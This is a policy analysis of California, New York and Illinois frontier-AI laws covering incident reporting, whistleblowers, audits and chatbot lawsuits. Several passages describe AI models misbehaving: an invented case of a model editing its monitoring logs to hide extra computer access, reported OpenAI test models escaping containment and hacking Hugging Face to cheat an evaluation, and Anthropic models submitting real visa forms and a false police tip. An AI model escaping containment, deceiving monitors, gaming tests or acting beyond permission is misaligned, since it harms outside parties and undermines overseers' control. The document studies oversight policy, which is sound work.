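Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which can be earlier than discovery. Under California's rule, a lab that suspects an incident could investigate for a month before deciding that it has discovered one, and then take another 15 days to report it. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed California's rule for New York during negotiations over the RAISE Act, but legislative leaders won the shorter deadline and the earlier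 start, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

All three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This rule applies only to events that already meet the definition of an incident. If thieves took a model's weights and seemed about to use them in an attack, the rule would probably not apply, because the theft would not yet have injured anyone.

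The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Developers do not have to explain the cause, say which tests missed the problem or describe what they will change, so the reporting rules by themselves add little to a lab's safety records.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a lab has three incidents. In the first, one of its agents breaks into an outside company's server and copies customer files. The breach costs $5 million to clean up but injures nobody. In the second, an intruder copies the weights of the lab's best model, and there is no sign yet that anyone has used them. In the third, a model at work inside the lab edits the logs that staff use to monitor it, hiding that it has given itself access to more computers.

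| Event | Is it a critical safety incident? | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent enters an outside company's systems | Probably not: no injury, and damage far below $1 billion | No report | No report | No report |
| Stolen weights | Not until someone is injured as a result | No report yet; then 15 days from discovery | No report yet; then 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | No report yet; then 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
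| Model deceives its monitors | Yes, if this materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |

The lab may never have to report the stolen weights, because a thief can run a copied model for years without the lab finding out what the model did. The theft could still show that the lab broke a security promise in its framework, which is a separate violation.

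The lab is the first to judge whether the model's deception must be reported. Its engineers might decide that the model was only working around a limit on computing power and had not materially increased catastrophic risk. Deceiving a customer's monitors would not qualify under the fourth item, which covers only deception of the developer.

### The Hugging Face breach

Something close to the first invented case happened in July 2026. Two models in internal testing at OpenAI got out of their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the models had worked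 together through message boards, without human involvement.

Before the hack, OpenAI's agents had carried out a breakout that lasted months, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the hack, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. SB 53 did not require any of these disclosures.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that California said the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The reason is easy to see for the first three kinds of incident in the definition, since there were no reported injuries or signs of damage near $1 billion.

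The fourth kind is less clear-cut. The models were being tested, but presumably not for whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations might not have applied. The state could have concluded that breaking out of a test environment isn't deception. It could also have concluded that the breakout did not materially increase catastrophic risk, but that would fit poorly with how seriously OpenAI took it.

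Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom was wrong to veto Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, according to Pho. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Its list of incidents included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested and the critical failure of a developer's controls. The Hugging Face breach fits that list much better.

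OpenAI responded with the two-week training pause and closer monitoring that it announced in August. In a statement quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, it said the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the controls the company now uses. Frontier models train without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced *safety cases*, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff,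 and another before release.

OpenAI made these substantial changes to testing and documentation after failures that it apparently did not have to report to California. But the Hugging Face breach had a victim outside the company, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep it quiet. A lab can more easily hide a failure that affects only its own systems. Compulsory reporting could therefore be most useful for such failures, but the current laws cover them only if they involve serious deception.

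### OpenAI's request and California's response

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. Constantin describes this as the first time a major lab has called for changes to the act. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

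Its definition of a serious incident closely matched what had just happened. It covered conduct that could get past an outside party's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information". The word "could" might extend it to failed attempts. But the definition would not cover theft of a lab's own weights, or a model that deceived its monitors without attacking anyone else.

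Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from competition, because smaller developers would find the extra staff and monitoring harder to afford. OpenAI had used a similar argument against state regulation in 2025. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary. California could reduce the burden on smaller developers by applying the monitoring duty only to large frontier developers, as it does with the framework requirement.

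Newsom addressed the question of definitions in California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on September 18. A governor cannot amend a statute by order, so he told the Government Operations Agency to send him recommendations by November 16. They were to cover whether to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition, including those that large labs had recently disclosed. They were also to cover an off switch for frontier models and auditors based inside the labs.

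The agency's recommendations, released on November 18, went further than the order. They propose wider incident reporting, independently verified plans for containing and shutting down a model, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Legislators would still have to write and pass a new definition. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

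### Does a duty to report create a duty to detect?

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions that its models had taken during testing. In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

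Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

Neither case appears to be a critical safety incident. Even if the false tip had been one, California's 15-day reporting period would have started only when Anthropic discovered the tip in late September, so Anthropic could have met the deadline despite missing the problem for two months.

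None of the three laws directly requires a lab to look for incidents. New York and Illinois make it harder for a lab to put off concluding that an incident occurred, but their reporting deadlines still depend on what the lab has learned. This gives a lab the same advantage from ignorance that Shavell identified in negligence rules that judge a company only by what it knew.

The breach rules under the federal Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) are stricter. They treat a hospital as having discovered a breach on the first day it would have known about it with "reasonable diligence". If SB 53 had a similar rule, a lab that failed to check its agents' logs for two months could miss the reporting deadline before it knew there was anything to report.

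A large lab's framework must cover how the lab identifies critical safety incidents, so the lab can use it to commit itself to detecting them. A specific promise to review certain logs every day would be enforceable, though the lab would have to do little if it promised only "suitable monitoring".

Reporting can also make a careful lab look worse. Suppose two labs each have 20 reportable incidents in a year. One monitors its models closely and finds 18, while the other finds 4. If officials judge safety by the number of reports, the lab with better monitoring appears more than four times as dangerous. Officials would need to know how each lab searches for incidents before comparing the totals.

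OpenAI's proposal to make monitoring compulsory would deal with this problem more directly than a shorter deadline. It would also cost much more, because close monitoring uses a lot of computing power, whereas a report of a known incident takes a few hours to write.

### Who learns about an incident?

There appears to be no public count of the incident reports California has received. From January 1, 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly reports with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first report is due in 2028, and Illinois's by January 2029. If California's first total is zero, it will be hard to interpret, because there may have been no qualifying incidents, or labs may have missed some or decided that the incidents they found did not meet the definition.

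All three states exempt individual incident reports from public-records requests. Officials can send the reports to other parts of government, and California's attorney general can use the information to decide whether to investigate. But customers, journalists and other labs may learn nothing from a report. The laws also do not require a lab to tell an outside company that one of the lab's models has broken into the company's systems.

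Laws on stolen personal data take the opposite approach by requiring companies to notify the people affected. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) measured the effect of these laws in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, using identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. States adopted the laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states with a law to changes in states that did not yet have one.

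They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. Such breaches caused at most about 35 percent of known identity thefts at the time, so the laws probably reduced identity theft overall by no more than about 2 percent. The true effect may have been somewhat larger, because people who receive a breach notice may be more likely to recognise identity theft and report it.

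Companies may have improved their security to avoid sending embarrassing letters, or recipients may have protected themselves by watching their accounts. The study could not separate these explanations. A confidential report about an AI model doesn't help the public protect itself and embarrasses the lab less, so it probably has a smaller effect on precautions. AI incident reporting would be more comparable if states required labs to notify victims, or published a description of each incident once the lab had fixed the weakness.

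Publishing a description of a failure too early could help attackers, and a candid description could help a plaintiff prove what the lab knew. Confidential reporting avoids some of these risks, but it works best when officials use the reports to warn others.

### What aviation learned from near-misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

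The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national programme for reporting such mistakes in 1975. Pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove identifying details, look for patterns and send out warnings. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally does not impose a fine or suspension, though this protection excludes crimes and accidents.

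NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports. This is strong evidence that people will describe their own mistakes if they trust the recipient and have something to gain. The number of reports does not show how many accidents the system prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period. NASA also cannot use the reports to measure how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

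The frontier laws provide confidentiality but no similar protection from penalties, so a lab that reports an incident can still face a penalty if the report reveals that it broke its framework. Full immunity would be hard to justify for a lab that had ignored its own safety rules, but a state could offer it for near-misses that the lab reported promptly and did not cause deliberately.

Anonymity would also be harder to provide than in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly similar routes. Only a few companies train frontier models, so readers could probably guess which lab had reported a breakout from an unusual test environment. A neutral body could still share the technical lesson with other labs and keep the rest of the report private.

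The US government began to build something similar in October 2026, when NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance on incidents during AI training and evaluation. Hoefer explains that the guidance creates channels for labs to report near-misses, meaning events that did not become incidents but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It also recommends that labs keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. The state reporting rules require none of these steps.

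### How wide should the definition be?

The federal guidance uses a much wider category than the state laws do. A *control incident* occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the rules or security measures its operator set to limit it. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident.

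New York's original bill was also broader than the law that replaced it. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill covered autonomous behaviour no user had requested, the theft or escape of weights, critical failures of controls, and unauthorised use. Each had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but nobody had to be injured.

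| Definition | Agent enters an outside company's systems; no injury | Stolen weights; no injury yet | Model deceives the lab's monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current California, New York and Illinois laws | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered if catastrophic risk materially increased |
| New York's original bill | Covered if there is evidence of increased risk | Covered if there is evidence of increased risk | Probably covered if there is evidence of increased risk |
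| OpenAI's August proposal | Covered if confidential information is at risk | Not covered | Covered only if the model also threatens an outside party |
| Federal control incident, voluntary | Covered if nobody instructed the agent to do it and it broke the operator's controls | Not covered if a person stole them | Covered if significant |

A definition can also be too broad. Suppose five labs each run a million agent tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 includes a minor breach of the lab's rules. If labs had to report every breach, the state would receive 50 reports a day, or about 18,000 a year. If one breach in 1,000 affected an outside company's systems and labs had to report only those, the state would receive about 18 reports a year, which a small office could investigate properly.

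Banking rules illustrate the risk of too many reports. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the government and can face large fines for missing money laundering. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts shows that very high fines can lead banks to report transactions they do not find particularly suspicious. Officials then get more reports but less useful information, because they cannot easily tell which ones matter.

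This danger is smaller under the frontier laws, because a maximum penalty of $1 million or $3 million gives a large lab little reason to report everything. The known serious cases also seem few enough that a definition covering all of them would not overwhelm a state office. California's governor referred in November to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

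Deciding which events need an urgent response is harder. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, found that companies' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it.

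A state could require notice within 72 hours when a model enters outside systems without permission, when someone steals frontier weights, or when a model seriously undermines its lab's monitoring. Labs could report less serious control failures and near-misses in a regular summary. California already receives summaries of labs' assessments of the risks from using their models internally, usually every three months, so it would not need a new kind of filing.

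States may also be able to use the federal work. The California and New York laws allow officials to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A lab could then choose to follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules. Even voluntary guidance would then be binding on the lab, because failing to follow it would violate state law. New York would still receive copies of the reports, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. Illinois also requires the federal document to include independent audits, so guidance on incidents alone would not qualify there.

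More reports would also require more staff to read them. Illinois charges large frontier developers for the cost of administering its act, including any shortfall from earlier years, so it could pay for extra staff without taking money from other programmes. California's SB 53 has no such fee, so if the state widens its definition, the Office of Emergency Services will need either new money from the legislature or a way to charge the labs.

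## Who checks that a lab follows its published safety rules?

A lab can promise in its framework to test every new model for biological risks and then report in a system card that it did. The lab writes both documents, so someone else has to check them against what its staff did. Attorneys general can sue over a broken promise, employees may be the first to know about one, and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028.

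### Attorneys general

Only an attorney general can seek a penalty from a lab for breaking its published safety framework. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, appears not to have brought any case or collected any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta told a business conference in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were "a top priority for our office" (Cheng, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*). He also said that his office was looking at the Hugging Face breach. Pho reported that California had already said the breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so a case would need another basis, such as a promise about containment that OpenAI had broken.

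The fines are tiny for the biggest labs. A lab with $60 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum fine per violation, about every nine minutes. An attorney general would have to prove 600 violations, each fined at the maximum, for the penalties to reach 1 percent of that revenue. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, reports that an earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum for catastrophic incidents at $10 million, which is about an hour and a half of the same lab's revenue.

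A lawsuit could hurt a lab in other ways by forcing it to hand over internal records and defend its safety work in public. But the attorney general first needs a reason to suspect a violation. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, critics could point to OpenAI's own description of its monitoring in a system card. If a lab skipped a promised test and did not disclose that, the attorney general might never find out unless an employee reported it.

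### Whistleblowers

SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for "assessing, managing or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, according to *California Enacts New AI Safety and Transparency Laws*, by the law firm Paul Hastings. These employees can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. If the lab retaliates, they can sue for damages, a court order and legal fees, according to *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

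The Illinois General Assembly used the same definition of a covered employee. From 2027, large labs there must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the whistleblower monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. A director accused of wrongdoing does not receive the report of that wrongdoing.

The Illinois act itself provides weaker remedies. Its penalty clause does not mention retaliation, and the act does not create a right to sue. An employee fired for speaking up would have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act, which the new law leaves in place.

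Critics of SB 53 object mainly that its whistleblower protections cover too few people. Early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but a final amendment removed most of them. Winshell notes that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also criticised the rules but welcomed the secure reporting channel and the requirement to tell workers about their rights.

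According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, employees can do some of this checking. California already protects employees who report that their employer has broken the law. Because SB 53 makes a lab's safety framework legally binding, that protection also covers any employee who reports a breach of the framework, whatever their job.

Suppose an engineer who maintains a lab's servers notices that the lab never ran a test it promised in its framework. The older law protects her if she reports it. If she instead believes that a model is dangerous even though the lab kept every promise, she has no violation to report, and SB 53 does not cover her because safety is not her job. Employees will be in this second position more often when the framework is vague. A contractor hired to attack the model might have no protection under SB 53 in either case, despite knowing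 more about its weaknesses than most employees.

### Illinois's yearly audit

California nearly required audits too. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, with a delay to let the young auditing industry grow. By September, legislators had dropped the audits, which were to start in 2030, in response to opponents' concerns.

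Illinois will require independent audits two years earlier than California would have. A large developer must hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after it first counts as large. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that labs run a trial audit before then to find problems early.

The auditor must determine whether the lab has "substantially complied" with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, risk summaries and truthful statements. The audit does not have to cover the sections on incident reports and whistleblowers, although the framework must cover how the lab identifies and responds to incidents. The auditor must describe any material departure from the rules and the reason for it. The auditor must also assess the lab's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority.

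The lab chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier AI safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists.

The lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and the act lets them request access to the report only "with redactions". The lab must keep the full version while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so an investigator could still seek it later.

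An unfavourable audit carries no automatic penalty, but it could give an attorney general evidence that is otherwise hard to get. It could also help California, because a lab will probably use one framework for all three states. Their laws are similar enough that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard. If an Illinois auditor reports that the lab broke that framework, a future California attorney general can read the published version of the report and sue under SB 53.

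### Auditing promises and testing models

The Illinois audit checks whether a lab follows its own rules, unlike an independent test of a model, which assesses whether the model is dangerous.

Suppose a lab promises in its safety framework to ask each new model 200 questions about making pathogens, and to add safeguards if the model answers more than 60 correctly. One model answers 50 correctly, and the lab releases it. A compliance auditor would check that the lab tested the right version, counted correctly and got the promised approval, and the lab would pass. An independent tester might find that the same model answers 110 correctly when a user breaks each question into smaller steps.

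Conversely, a lab with a harmless model could fail its audit because managers approved the release two days before a promised review.

The law firm Cooley expects AI audits to involve judgments about model safety and whether safeguards work. An Illinois auditor could make some of these judgments, because a lab that promised effective safeguards has arguably broken its promise if they don't work. But the act does not require the auditor to test any model. If the lab's framework sets an easy test, the auditor can recommend better compliance procedures but cannot require a harder test.

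### California's voluntary assessments

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. It requires California's Government Operations Agency to set rules by January 1, 2028 for designating *independent verification organizations*, which are outside assessors with proven expertise in judging the risks of AI systems. These assessors could do the model testing that Illinois leaves out. Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the scheme as voluntary, and the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), confirms that no developer has to hire an assessor.

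An assessor may take market-rate payment from the lab it assesses, but not payment that depends on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing assessors and consider matters such as misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest and poor records. Each assessor must report every year on its methods and relevant changes to its funding, but it does not have to publish its findings about any lab.

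A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026), which must be fully working by January 1, 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*). An early version of the bill also set minimum standards for any AI audit that a state law requires (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1405*, 2025).

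Illinois will thus require audits but have no system for approving auditors. California will have such a system, but no California law will make a frontier lab use an auditor. A lab could hire a California-designated organisation for its Illinois audit. SB 813 encourages this by directing the agency to accept, where practicable, work done to meet similar requirements elsewhere.

#### What an assessment is worth in court

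If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an assessor's audit of that system under an SB 813 standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A lab can present the audit as evidence that it was careful, and the plaintiff can argue that the audit was too narrow or that the lab ignored its findings. Failing to meet an SB 813 standard does not by itself make a lab liable.

The 2025 draft of SB 813 offered labs much more. The attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed, subject to rebuttal, that its developer had used reasonable care, according to the versions of the bill collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

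Suppose a chatbot's advice injures a user a month after the model passes an outside assessment. Under the draft, the jury would have started by assuming the developer was careful, whereas the final law lets the jury hear about the assessment and decide how much it proves. The user has to prove carelessness under either version, but the draft would have made that harder and might have ended weak cases before trial.

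Without the presumption, labs have less reason to volunteer for an SB 813 audit. The presumption could also have encouraged symbolic compliance by giving labs a reason to look for a certificate that was easy to get, and that reason is now weaker. The agency has until 2028 to identify standards, so labs may have to wait before they can use an audit in court.

### What made auditors honest in Gujarat

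The Illinois and California rules both let a lab choose and pay its own checker. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India.

Factories there with a high potential to pollute already had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years. The regulator's programme assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Soon after the auditors' visits, other technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

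Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were making up results that would pass.

Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference was not simply due to honest auditors joining it. Factories could no longer count on a favourable report, which gave them more reason to clean up. They then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most.

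The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, rechecks or bonuses. But it is unusually strong evidence that auditors' honesty depends on who hires them and whether anyone checks their work.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois, from 2028 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The factory | Random assignment | The lab | The lab, if it wants one |
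| Who pays? | The factory | A central fund | The lab | Usually the lab |
| Does anyone repeat the work? | Not routinely | Yes, for a random sample | No requirement | No requirement |
| What discourages a false report? | Little | Rechecks, then bonuses for accuracy | Published methods and a named lead auditor | Possible loss of state designation |

Illinois's ban on fees that depend on an audit's results removes the most direct pressure on auditors, but they still know that the lab can hire someone else next year. Publishing the auditor's methods and the lead auditor's signature puts some of the auditor's reputation at stake. However, outsiders can't easily discover a false finding if the lab has redacted the evidence.

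Illinois could copy the Gujarat system fairly cheaply. The state already plans to charge large labs for the cost of administering the act, so legislators could have it collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. If it audited ten labs a year and had a second team repeat a fifth of the audits, it would need two extra audits a year. California's agency could use rechecks to decide which assessors should lose their designation, though it would probably need access to the labs' records.

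Rechecking an AI lab's safety tests would be harder than rechecking a factory's chimney emissions, because a second team could repeat a test only if the lab had kept the same version of the model and detailed instructions. Earlier bills in California and New York would have required labs to keep test records detailed enough to repeat the tests, which would have made rechecking much easier, but legislators dropped that requirement.

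### When companies keep promises they wrote themselves

The frontier laws also depend on a company following rules it wrote for itself. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when companies do this, using data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act.

The federal Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Companies that used this policy were in effect committing to police themselves. Short and Toffel examined which of them later improved their compliance and which had made a mostly symbolic commitment.

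Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on a company's willingness to comply but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

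The study compared companies that had made their own choices, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Gujarat trial. Regulators may also have watched some facilities closely for reasons that affected how those facilities later behaved. Inspectors of industrial plants also had clearer standards to apply than anyone inspecting an AI lab would.

The finding about surveillance supports the Illinois design of yearly audits. California receives summaries of labs' internal risk assessments but does not regularly check whether labs keep their promises. A yearly audit would do some of that checking, and would also apply to a lab's main competitors. But the regulators in the study could punish a facility, so an auditor hired by the lab is a weaker substitute unless an attorney general acts on the reports.

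California's voluntary scheme fits the finding about threats better, since labs that volunteer for an assessment are probably more willing to act on it. Its main weakness, given the finding about poor compliers, is that careless labs can opt out, so the labs that pay for assessments may be careful ones that hardly need them.

### Is anyone ready to do the audits?

Few people have the technical knowledge to audit a frontier lab, and labs compete to hire them. Ziosi and coauthors, in their report on SB 53, think California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. The careers of people who worked on the report illustrate the shortage, as one writer now works at Anthropic, another at California's Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser at OpenAI.

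Supporters of compulsory audits can reply that auditors will not train for work that no lab is required to buy, and that Illinois left about 18 months between signing the law and starting the audits. Illinois will not need many auditors either, since METR counted twelve companies with frontier safety policies, and some of those may be too small for the audit requirement. But a small market makes it harder for auditors to stay independent of the labs. If four firms shared eight labs equally, losing one lab would halve a firm's audit business.

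Auditors also lack agreed standards. Illinois requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the profession developed these standards mainly for checking financial accounts and internal controls, not for judging whether a model can deceive its monitors. In New York City's hiring audits, practitioners could not agree on who counted as a legitimate auditor.

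This is less of a problem when auditing whether a lab kept its promises, because the auditor can use the lab's own framework as the standard. If the framework names two tests, the auditor can check whether the lab ran them without deciding which tests are best. Vague promises are still hard to check, but SB 813's working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, may eventually produce more detailed standards.

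Labs also have good reason to worry about security, because an auditor's laptop could hold unpublished test results, details of weaknesses in safeguards, or trade secrets. Illinois lets labs require auditors to work on the premises and lets them restrict copying and note-taking. Auditors can also do much of a compliance audit from test logs and approval records, without access to the model's weights.

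An auditor who can't keep notes because of these precautions will struggle to defend a critical finding, and a second team will struggle to recheck it. The act entitles auditors to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, but does not specify what happens if the lab's security rules restrict that access.

### Auditors inside the labs

Auditors based at a lab could examine sensitive records without taking them off-site and see decisions as staff made them. An auditor who visits once a year might not learn about a cancelled test until ten months after the model's release.

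On December 7, 2026, California legislators received the ASSURE Act, a bill to check that AI companies follow their published safety rules. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) lists two advocacy groups, the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, as co-sponsors. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. State officials could stop a company from training a model in an emergency, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026).

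Auditors who work beside a lab's staff every day may come to share the staff's outlook or hope for a job at the lab. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faces a similar risk with the inspectors it stations at power plants, so it limits how long each can stay at one site. Its inspectors are also government employees, so a plant's operator can't replace one it dislikes. If California let labs choose and pay their resident auditors, those auditors would have better access than the Gujarat auditors had, but much the same incentive to report good news.

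## What have lawsuits over chatbot harm changed in testing and design?

An auditor under the Illinois law will check whether a lab kept its own promises. When an injured person sues, a court can judge the lab by what a careful company would have done, whatever the lab promised. Since October 2024, bereaved families, users and at least nine states have sued chatbot makers, accusing them of negligence, making defective products or misleading consumers.

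No jury appears to have reached a verdict in these cases by early December 2026. But OpenAI and Character.AI, whose app lets users talk to invented characters, changed their products and some of their tests during the litigation.

### What a plaintiff has to show

Most plaintiffs combine negligence with two product-liability claims, defective design and failure to warn. Negligence concerns the company's conduct, so its testing is directly relevant. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), for example, accuses OpenAI of failing to test ChatGPT adequately. It also alleges that chief executive Sam Altman pushed out the GPT-4o model without enough safety review, and that the company ignored precautions its scientists had urged.

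A design claim concerns the product itself. Florida relies on two tests that courts commonly use. Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Florida argues that ordinary users do not expect a chatbot to make unprompted suggestions about self-harm. Under the *risk-benefit test*, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and plaintiffs usually try to show that a safer design was feasible.

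A chat transcript could be strong evidence that a product fell below users' expectations. A court weighing risks against benefits also needs to know how often the model gives dangerous replies and what a safer version would have cost. The lab's own evaluations may be the best evidence of both.

Florida's list of safer alternatives includes running the safety tests that OpenAI's scientists recommended and keeping the safety teams that OpenAI dissolved. These are company practices more than chatbot designs. The state would still have to show what safer product the extra testing would have produced.

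A warning costs little and doesn't change the model, so a company worried only about the failure-to-warn claim might write longer disclaimers instead of running more tests.

### Garcia and the question of what counts as a product

Strict liability applies to products, and courts disagree about whether software is one. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that social media platforms were not products under strict liability law, but let negligence claims against them continue. A chatbot maker that convinces a court its chatbot is not a product therefore still has to defend its testing against negligence claims.

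The first major ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, started using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she treated the app as a product where the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but allowed product-liability claims against the company, its founders and Google, the news site Futurism reported.

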